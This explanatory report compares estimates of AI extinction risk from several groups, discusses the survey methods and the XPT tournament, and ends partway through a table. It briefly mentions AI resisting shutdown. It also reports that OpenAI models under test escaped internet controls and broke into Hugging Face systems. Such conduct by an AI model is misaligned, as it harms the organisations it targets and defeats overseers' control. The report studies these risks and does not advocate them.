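# AI Extinction Risk: Machine Learning Researchers' Estimates Compared with Those of Other Groups

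## What is being compared, and what are the headline numbers?

AI extinction risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause the death of all or nearly all humans. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes the two routes that worry experts most. People could use very capable AI to make weapons, such as biological ones, or AI systems could escape human control and resist attempts to shut them down. Neither has happened, so there is no frequency to measure, only estimates. Since 2016, researchers have asked several groups how likely they think AI extinction is, and some prominent individuals have given their own estimates.

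Machine learning researchers' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is about 5%. People with outstanding forecasting records give well under 1%, and people who work on AI safety often give 20% or more. Heads of AI companies have named figures between 10% and 25%. In polls, about half the public calls extinction from AI likely.

### What a probability means here

A meteorologist who forecasts a 30% chance of rain tomorrow can draw on physics and on records of thousands of earlier days with similar weather. There is no such record for human extinction, so a probability for it is subjective, meaning it expresses how strongly one person believes it will happen. Someone who says 5% finds extinction about as believable as blindly drawing a red ball from an urn with 5 red balls and 95 white ones. Two people can study the same evidence and report different probabilities without either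 making an arithmetic mistake.

Some combinations of estimates are inconsistent. Extinction by 2100 cannot be less probable than extinction by 2050, and "extinction or loss of control" cannot be less probable than extinction alone. The usual way to test a forecaster's accuracy is to collect many forecasts and check whether, for example, about one in ten of the events they rated at 10% happened. This works for elections and wars, but not for human extinction, which is a single event that nobody would survive to check the forecasts against.

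Some people estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reproduces an example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who considered the period up to 2070. Carlsmith put a 65% chance on it becoming possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level. Given that, he put 80% on there being strong incentives to build and deploy them. He put 40% on safe versions being much harder to build than versions that seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy. Finally, he put 65% on some deployed systems then seeking power on a scale that does, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying these four judgements gives about 14% (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65).

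Critics find this kind of precision misleading. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign", because nobody has measured or calculated anything. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, puts the risk at 10–20% but, as Scribner reports, also says that anyone who gives such a probability is offering a gut feeling. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, concede that no standard method exists for making these estimates but still consider them useful for policy.

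Shendruk is right that these numbers are not measurements. But that applies to low numbers as much as high ones, since people who dismiss the risk are also estimating its size and have no better data. Words are also less precise than numbers, because "unlikely" can mean one in twenty or one in a million, which call for very different responses. The estimates are good evidence of what people believe, but it is harder to tell whether those beliefs are accurate.

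### Median and mean

Most groups' answers appear in print as a single figure, and the choice of figure matters a great deal. Suppose five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%. The median is the middle answer when they stand in order, here 5%. The mean is the total divided by the number of people:

(0 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 64) / 5 = 80 / 5 = 16%

Four of the five people answered below the mean. If the most worried person had said 94% instead of 64%, the mean would rise to 22% and the median would not change.

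In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 1,321 machine learning researchers one version of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. The bottom of that range must lie between 0% and the median of 5%, so the top lies between 19% and 24%. At least a quarter of these researchers therefore put the risk at 19% or more, which the median alone doesn't show.

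The median, 5%, better represents a typical respondent's view. The mean, 16%, is the probability you would get on average by adopting the answer of a randomly chosen respondent. Neither figure is the share of researchers who expect extinction. In a small group with very low answers, one high answer can change the mean a lot. Among 88 people, a single answer of 50% adds more than half a percentage point to it, which is more than the superforecasters' median estimate.

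### Extinction, disempowerment, catastrophe and p(doom)

"Extinction" in this debate usually allows for a few survivors. The most detailed forecasting exercise on the subject is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Its organisers defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, which today would be over 800 million people.

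Disempowerment is the permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its own future. It need not involve any deaths, and people might even live comfortably. Grace and colleagues asked about extinction and disempowerment in one question, using the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Many writers use the term "existential risk" for both outcomes. Grey and Segerie define it as a threat from which humanity could never recover its full potential, which also includes a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove.

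The loosest term is p(doom), short for "probability of doom". It began as insiders' shorthand for a person's best guess at how likely AI is to cause disaster on the largest scale. Scribner notes that some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Comparing two people's p(doom) figures therefore may not show whether they agree.

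In the XPT, the same people forecast both outcomes, and their median estimates were much higher for a catastrophe from AI than for extinction. For the period to 2100, Hadshar gives the AI specialists' medians as 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%.

### The groups and their figures

In this report, machine learning researchers are people who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, whether or not they are interested in AI risk. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed them repeatedly, and 2,778 took part in the 2023 round. Superforecasters are people who stood out for accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two. Few have special knowledge of AI. AI safety researchers work on reducing severe risks from advanced AI, at companies, universities or non-profits.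 The heads of AI companies run the firms that build the most capable systems, and their estimates come from interviews and public remarks. The general public's estimates come from opinion polls.

The XPT included about 30 AI specialists, whom news stories sometimes call "AI experts" and who are easy to confuse with the machine learning researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. They volunteered for months of debate about existential risks, and are a far smaller and less typical group than the thousands in those surveys. Their 3% estimate for extinction from AI also differs from the more widely quoted 6% in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which is the median among experts of all kinds for extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases.

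| Group | Headline figure | Year | Event | Time horizon | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, from AI | None | 1,321 |
| Superforecasters | Median 0.38% | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 humans left, because of AI | By 2100 | 88 |
| XPT AI experts | Median 3% | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 humans left, because of AI | By 2100 | 29 |
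| AI safety researchers | Median 25%, mean 34% | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, cause unspecified | Before 2100 | 59, all attendees of one meeting of leading figures |
| Heads of AI companies | 25% (Dario Amodei, Anthropic); up to 20% (Elon Musk, xAI) | 2025 (Amodei); various (Musk) | Things going "really, really badly" (Amodei); extinction or "doom" (Musk) | None given | Individual remarks |
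| General public | About half call it likely | Various | Differs by poll | Differs by poll | Differs by poll |

These rows cover different questions. Only some include disempowerment, and only some have a deadline. Amodei's phrase has no fixed meaning. The last row counts people rather than giving a probability, so a poll in which half the respondents call extinction likely is not an estimate of a 50% chance of extinction.

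Some of these differences can push answers in only one direction, though the size of the effect is unclear. Adding disempowerment to the event or removing the deadline cannot lower a consistent person's answer. So if the machine learning researchers had answered about extinction alone, by 2100, their median should have been 5% or lower.

People tend to leave out details of this kind when they cite an estimate. Grey and Segerie cite a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years from the 2023 survey, although the respondents were estimating the risk of extinction or disempowerment. Shendruk quotes an AI researcher's estimate for "the next decade" and a few lines later describes it as a forecast for 2030.

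### September 2026

That last estimate was part of an episode that moved the subject from specialist forums to the front pages. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for fellow senators. According to Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026), part of the background was a July incident in which OpenAI models undergoing a security test got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at the AI company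 Hugging Face. Security specialists who spoke to Hall saw such incidents more as a case for better security practice than as a sign of approaching extinction. Coverage soon spread to other countries, including Greece, where ERT Open published *Στο κατώφλι ενός... ΑΙ Αρμαγεδδώνα* (2026) two days after the posts. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) described working through the arguments seriously for the first time and remarked that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position.

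Much of the alarm came from the numbers, which people inside and outside the field interpreted differently. Axios observed that people at an AI company may say "10%" to mean they are enormously uncertain about something unprecedented, whereas most people hear it as if an aircraft maker's safety chief had announced a one-in-ten chance of disaster before take-off.

Differences in the questions must explain some of the gap between 0.38% and 25%, but not all of it. The superforecasters and the AI specialists in the XPT answered an identical question in the same months, and their medians still differed by a factor of eight. They also had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither group materially changed the other's views.

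No group's estimates obviously deserve the most weight. Machine learning researchers know the technology, but Grace and colleagues are not aware of any unusual forecasting skill among them. The superforecasters have that skill on questions that resolve within a year or two. AI safety researchers have probably thought about the problem longest, but many chose the work because they were already worried.

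## What do machine learning researchers estimate?

The 5% median comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but they had not appeared by mid-2026. The newest published estimates were therefore collected in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched.

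### How the survey works

Most machine learning research appears at conferences, and the leading ones are highly competitive. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from two of these, NeurIPS and ICML, to take its survey. For 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from a year of publications at the six venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. After 1,607 addresses failed, 18,459 people remained, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents.

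Researchers needed only one paper at one of these venues to qualify, so the sample is not limited to eminent figures. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years.

The organisers wanted to include people with no interest in AI risk, because a survey answered only by worried people would overstate how worried researchers are. They described the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In a pilot, they offered $50 to one group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone. They also sent an announcement in advance and several reminders afterwards.

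Most questions went to a random portion of the respondents, and nobody saw the whole survey. This is why only 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents answered the question behind the headline figure. According to AI Impacts, 96% of the people who saw a given question answered it, on average. Some readers have wrongly assumed that everyone who didn't answer the headline question skipped it. Random assignment also allows researchers to test the effect of wording. If two random groups get slightly different questions and give clearly different answers, the wording is probably responsible.

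### The questions and the answers

Nearly every respondent was asked about extinction risk twice. In one question, they had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) "will at some point exist". HLMI means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100 percentage points among five possible long-run effects on humanity: "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)", good, neutral, bad, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts has used this question since 2016.

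In the other, each respondent saw one of three more direct questions, which chance decided:

- The plain version, which produced the headline figure, began "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing" and then named extinction or disempowerment in the words quoted earlier.
- The loss-of-control version named the same outcome but replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
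- The 100-year version was the plain version with "within the next 100 years" at the end.

The organisers added the plain and loss-of-control versions in 2022 to check whether people who assigned probability to "extremely bad" meant extinction or something milder, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). The 100-year version followed in 2023.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
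|---|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome question, share on "extremely bad" | Median 5% | Median 5%, mean 14% (559 people) | Median 5%, mean 9% (2,704 people) |
| Plain version | Not in survey | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| Loss-of-control version | Not in survey | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
| 100-year version | Not in survey | Not in survey | Median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 people) |

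The medians have hardly changed in seven years. The 10% median for loss of control is odd because extinction through loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, yet the loss-of-control version of the question drew higher estimates than the plain version in both years. No individual contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both versions. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the two means for 2023 differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between two samples like these). Mentioning a concrete cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

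Answers differed modestly but meaningfully across the three versions, with the share of researchers who answered 10% or more ranging from 41.2% to 51.4%. The jump in the median from 5% to 10% makes the difference look larger because people tend to answer in round numbers. The median can stay at 5% as the share of higher answers grows, then jump to 10% once slightly more than half of respondents answer 10% or more.

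In 2023, the mean probability given to the "extremely bad" outcome in the five-outcome question was 9%, much lower than the 16.2% mean for the plain version. This is surprising because the five-outcome question should produce higher estimates, if anything. Its respondents assume HLMI will exist, and "extremely bad" can include disasters short of extinction. They may give the worst outcome a lower probability because they have to divide 100 points among five outcomes, including good ones.

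It is also hard to say whether researchers became less worried between 2022 and 2023. On the five-outcome question, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The plain version shows no such fall, but only 149 people answered it in 2022, too few to detect a modest one. AI Impacts found that the share who put at least 50% on an extremely bad outcome had risen from 3% to 9% between 2016 and 2022.

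Adding a 100-year deadline to the question made little difference. The median was the same as without the deadline, and the mean was 1.8 percentage points lower, a gap small enough to be partly due to chance. Most respondents who see a serious risk apparently expect it within a century.

AI Impacts combined extinction with disempowerment to capture any outcome that is effectively the end of humanity, but concedes that it therefore doesn't know how much of the estimate is for literal extinction. Grace thinks there is some evidence that the share is low. Some respondents commented that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind, and in Grace's experience AI researchers often care more about those.

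### The people who did not answer

About 85% of the people with working addresses did not take part. If they are much less worried than those who did, the 5% estimate is too high for the field as a whole. This possible non-response bias is the most serious statistical objection to the survey.

AI Impacts first replies that the survey's response rate is ordinary. A review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, and its findings would predict roughly 10% for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations. This is a fair defence against the charge of sloppiness, but a survey with an ordinary response rate can still be biased if the decision to take part was related to opinions about risk.

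Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably keener than others to respond to the survey, and a handful wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. To see how many such people there could be in the sample, the organisers asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, that the subject was a particular interest of theirs. Almost every safety researcher would presumably have chosen it, so they cannot make up much more than a tenth of the sample.

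The same question provides the best evidence against a large bias. Some respondents said they had thought about the subject "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times). Worry about AI is very unlikely to have drawn these people to the survey. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

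This finding makes it very unlikely that the 5% figure came about because alarmed researchers volunteered for the survey. It also means that many respondents had barely considered the matter before they were offered $50 to answer questions about it. They may be representative of their field, but estimates made on the spot draw little on expertise.

The finding also does not rule out the opposite bias, in which people refuse because they think the whole subject is foolish. The organisers have less evidence about this. Extinction first comes up on the third page of questions, and only around 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the final page, so few can have quit in protest. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Grace's account covers only twelve people who used it, and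 two of them gave reasons connected with their views, such as a fear that long-term risks draw attention away from present problems.

From this Grace takes a rough guess that 10% of non-respondents might stay away for reasons of opinion, and argues that the effect would be small. The arithmetic supports this. Out of every 100 people invited, 85 do not answer, and 10% of 85 is 8.5. Suppose that all 8.5 would have answered 0%, and that the remaining 91.5 think like the people who did respond. The median person among the 100 then stands at about the 45th percentile of the actual answers:

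8.5 + 0.454 × 91.5 ≈ 50

According to AI Impacts, the 45th percentile answer to the direct questions is still 5%. However, twelve people are far too few to establish the 10% rate of principled refusal. If that rate were several times higher, the true median could be well below 5%.

In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 results, published in October 2025, Grace and colleagues also compared the backgrounds of respondents and non-respondents. Most groups took part at similar rates, but there were exceptions. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment. Correcting for the low response among women would make the results a little less extreme, while correcting for the low response among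 people who studied in Asia would raise the estimates. Differences in background therefore give no strong reason to think that 5% is too high.

### The organisers and their questions

Other critics object more to the survey's organizers and questions than to its sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected several such complaints after the 2023 results appeared. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has come to regard AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons. Some researchers suspect that this view of AI has shaped the survey's questions.

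Grace answers that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias, and Grace argues that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on that and then distort the results. Invited researchers might also recognise the organisers and respond according to what they think of them. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different affiliations and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a group known for its alarm about AI), and some with none. The response rates showed no systematic difference, though Grace admits that this was not a careful experiment. The 2016 result is more convincing, because hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts then and the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was already 5%.

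These replies refute the claim that funders bought a result, but they are weaker against the subtler complaint that people who worry about extinction will naturally write surveys about it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from a "doomer" perspective, and objected in particular to having to assume that HLMI will be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the questions asked for speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

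Dietterich's point about HLMI applies to the five-outcome question, but the three direct versions make no assumption about HLMI, and their medians are at least as high. Van Erven is right that the plain version does not specify a mechanism. But the loss-of-control version does, and researchers who saw it gave larger estimates, so more detail of that kind would not have made the results less alarming.

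One criticism of the survey is that it plants the idea of extinction. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rulers before they saw any mention of extinction. The organisers put the direct question at the end. This order reduces the effect but does not remove it, because asking people for a probability of human extinction prompts them to think about it. Grace defends the direct question on the grounds that people used to claim that nobody who works in AI was worried, and only asking directly could show whether that was true.

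Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that the six venues do not include the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might rank the risks differently. She also suspects that the respondents are more junior than the field as a whole, since busy people tend to ignore unexpected email, as she did with her own invitation. AI Impacts found that responses from the four venues it added in 2023 closely matched those from the original two, but all six publish technical work, so the match is not evidence of what ethicists think.

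Dietterich's last criticism, that most respondents do not carry out a careful risk analysis when they write down a number, is the hardest to answer. Grace largely agrees. In the 2023 round, researchers put the date by which machines have an even chance of surpassing humans about 70 years later when asked about occupations instead of tasks, and AI Impacts lists such inconsistency among the survey's main weaknesses. It rejects a further objection, that people write 5% when they mean something far smaller. It argues that governments have to act on somebody's guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are better than most. This argument supports taking the answers seriously as a warning, but gives little reason to treat 5% as more accurate than 2% or 12%.

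### A larger survey with a different question

A team at University College London (UCL) thinks that asking for probabilities is the wrong approach. Its survey, first reported in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), has more respondents than any round of ESPAI with published results. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people with papers in a large online research repository, offering no payment. The final analysis covers 4,260 people. About three quarters said their job mostly involved AI, and 77% worked at universities or research organisations. The survey population is broader than ESPAI's because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

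ESPAI's response rate was roughly twice that of O'Donovan and colleagues' survey when both are counted the same way. AI Impacts, which runs ESPAI, has compared its own 15% with 4% for the other survey, but the 4% counts only the 4,260 people in the final analysis, as a share of everyone invited. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished, and the team then dropped anyone who had not ticked the consent box. ESPAI's 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question and leaves failed email addresses out of the total. Including those addresses would lower it to about 14%.

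Instead of a probability, the UCL team asked: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents could write whatever they liked, and 3,718 did. Researchers then read the replies and sorted them into 51 categories, with up to three for a single reply. The most common worries were:

- malicious use, 10.6%
- misuse, 9.9%
- misinformation, 8.8%
- the effect on jobs, 7.1%

Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of replies. Two related categories, alignment and control (whether AI systems will do what humans want) and disempowerment, accounted for 4.0% and 1.0%. Together the three made up at most 8.4% of replies, since some replies may have fallen into more than one category.

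O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention extinction receives, and they argue that ESPAI's framing hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, goes further in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". But Karanam adds that the 3% doesn't capture all the concern, because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

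The title claims too much, because the share of people who put extinction first is very weak evidence of how probable they think it is. A researcher who believes that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and is certain to flood the internet with lies could reasonably worry more about the lies. In ESPAI, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, but when Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven AI-related scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, the spread of false information came top, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The two surveys are compatible, and together they suggest that most researchers regard extinction as a real possibility but not as the main thing to worry about.

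In the UCL survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. Those who think it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their chief worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who do not).

Other surveys of the field have also avoided asking for a probability of extinction or have focused on something else. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which had a response rate of 8%. The largest group (40.9%) saw both high risks and high benefits. Similarly, 64% of ESPAI respondents put some probability on both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome.

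### Views on slowing down

Researchers' views on how fast AI should develop may have shifted since 2023. In that year's ESPAI, respondents chose the rate of progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic for humanity. About 35% chose slower progress than at present, 38% chose faster progress and 27% chose the current speed. In the UCL survey the following summer, four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems.

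The apparent rise from 35% to more than half in three years is hard to interpret because the questions differ. A person can reject development "as quickly as possible" and still be content with the present speed, and a person who wants the frontier to slow down may be happy for the rest of AI to advance. Differences in who answered could also account for some of the rise. If opinion did shift that much, the change would be large and would fit with the public warnings from company insiders in September 2026.

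Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% has ample reason to want more caution, because extinction would kill everyone alive. Support for a slowdown therefore does not imply a particular probability of extinction. In the 2023 ESPAI, 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research higher priority, a far larger share than considered extinction likely.

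## What do superforecasters estimate?

The superforecasters reached their 0.38% estimate after four months of forecasting and debate in the XPT, whereas machine learning researchers gave their 5% estimate in an online survey, many without having thought much about the question before.

### The record behind the title

Superforecasters emerged from forecasting tournaments that IARPA, the research arm of the US director of national intelligence, funded between 2011 and 2015, according to Longterm Wiki. The psychologist Philip Tetlock led a team at the University of Pennsylvania that recruited members of the public to predict world events, such as who would win a foreign election, what the price of gold would be, or whether protests would break out in a particular country. The team scored the answers once the outcomes were known, and the people who were very accurate over a year or two became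 "superforecasters". Their results impressed the intelligence agencies so much that IARPA later offered $250,000 in prizes in a contest to beat them, according to Axios' *A contest to beat geopolitical "superforecasters"* (2019).

The skill seems to be real. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the XPT, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that research shows superforecasters staying accurate on new short-run questions. But Karger also pointed out that most of the evidence about good forecasting comes from events with a true probability between 20% and 80%. There is very little on rare events, because it takes so many of them to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Suppose someone gives a 0.38% chance to each of 23 unrelated events, and the true chance of each is 3%. The probability that none of them happens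 is

0.97²³ ≈ 0.50

So this forecaster would seem to have done very well half the time, despite underestimating every risk by a factor of eight. Hadshar adds that there is limited evidence that superforecasters are accurate about technical subjects such as AI, the distant future, or unprecedented events.

### How the tournament worked

The XPT brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. To recruit the experts, the organisers wrote to university departments, companies and think tanks and asked their contacts to spread the word. About 500 people applied, and research assistants checked their backgrounds. Of the 80 they chose, 32 specialised in AI. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run threats in general. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample, meaning people who were available and willing, and doesn't claim that they represent experts as a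 whole.

Every participant had to forecast the main dangers to humanity for 2030, 2050 and 2100, including dangers outside their own field. They also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run. The organisers spent about six months on definitions because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered outcomes ranging from annoyance to extinction.

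The forecasting had four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from mixed fields. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into teams containing both groups, who argued and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could update a last time.

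Participants also explained their reasoning in writing at every stage, which produced millions of words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. The organisers set aside more money to reward accuracy on the shorter-run questions, to be paid out in 2024 and 2030.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Those accuracy bonuses depend on a proper scoring rule, under which people do best on average by reporting what they really believe. A common example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance and says so can expect this penalty:

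0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.09

Saying 0% or 20% instead would raise the expected penalty to 0.10, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. But the rule can't score a forecast until the outcome is known. Few people in 2022 would care about a small bonus due in 2100, and nobody could collect one for correctly predicting extinction. Before the XPT, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

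The organisers instead used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Participants gave their own forecast for each question, then predicted the superforecasters' and experts' answers. They scored better the closer these predictions were to the groups' actual answers. The method relies on the target group being well informed. Participants who expect a group to weigh the evidence well should predict an answer close to their own best guess at the truth, but those who expect it to be biased can expect to score better by predicting the bias.

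Karger and collaborators had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions whose answers would soon be known. A third simply gave forecasts, another third earned money for accuracy, and the rest earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid one. Nobody knows whether the same holds for questions about 2100.

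The XPT's long-run forecasts were incentivised only indirectly, though Hadshar describes them simply as incentivised. According to Karger, participants were rewarded for their predictions of other people's answers, while the published estimates mainly use participants' own beliefs, which earned no reward. The superforecasters therefore had no direct financial incentive for their 0.38% estimate, though they had discussed it for months.

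The superforecasters and AI experts with the best reciprocal scores, which measure skill at predicting other people's views, gave lower median estimates of the probability of AI extinction by 2100 than their groups overall. The median was 0.088% for the top fifth of superforecasters, about a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. It was 0.24% for the top fifth of AI experts, compared with 3% for all AI experts. If this skill goes with accuracy about the distant future, that is a reason to favour the lower numbers.

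The pattern is weak evidence, however, partly because the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, while both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community and have often discussed forecasts together, and people tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone with a low estimate would therefore predict the superforecasters' low answers well, whether or not those answers are right.

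### The estimates

These are the medians that the Forecasting Research Institute published for AI:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, XPT AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, XPT AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

At one point in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger mistakenly gives the any-cause medians, 6% and 1%, as the medians for AI. Hadshar's summary lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while the Forecasting Research Institute's companion piece on nuclear risk lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The companion piece must be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI extinction.

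The superforecasters' estimates rise steeply with time. Their median for 2030 is one in a million. Of the risk they estimate by 2100, they place less than a tenth before 2050, while the AI experts place over a third of theirs before then, so the groups disagree about timing as well as size. The AI experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and about 8 times for 2100.

One reason for the low extinction figures was the difficulty of killing almost everyone. Several teams pointed to people who live far from any city. One noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, who alone would keep the population above the extinction threshold of 5,000. These teams argued that even a hostile AI would have little reason to hunt down people who pose no threat to it. Other participants replied that an AI would not need to hunt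 anyone if it changed the whole planet, for example by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding. It might also invent technologies that nobody has thought of.

The argument about remote survivors helps explain why both groups thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe. It cannot explain the whole gap between the groups, because the AI experts' estimate for catastrophe, which would leave up to 90% of people alive, was also nearly six times the superforecasters'.

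After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the 78 superforecasters who answered rose from 0.225% to 1% for extinction by 2100, and was 3% for extinction by 2200. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6% for 2100, and was 7% for 2200.

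The superforecasters' answers are hard to reconcile. In the tournament, their median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2060. If a typical superforecaster thinks AGI by 2070 is at least 50% likely, and puts the risk of extinction in that case at 1%, the overall risk should be at least 0.5%, more than double the 0.225% they gave. This doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent, because medians for different questions can come from different people and the two definitions of advanced AI differ. But it suggests that the superforecasters' figure could easily be two or three times higher if the organisers had asked for it differently. In a follow-up with the public, changing how the question was asked changed the answers by far more than that.

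Despite their low estimates, superforecasters still considered AI a priority for extra resources. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put another risk first only in the survey after the tournament, where they gave nuclear war the largest share of an imagined $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on such risks.

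### Nuclear war and pandemics

The superforecasters were less worried than the specialists about most dangers, so their low figure for AI is partly a general habit. For 2100, the medians compare as follows:

| Event | Superforecasters | Specialists in that danger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
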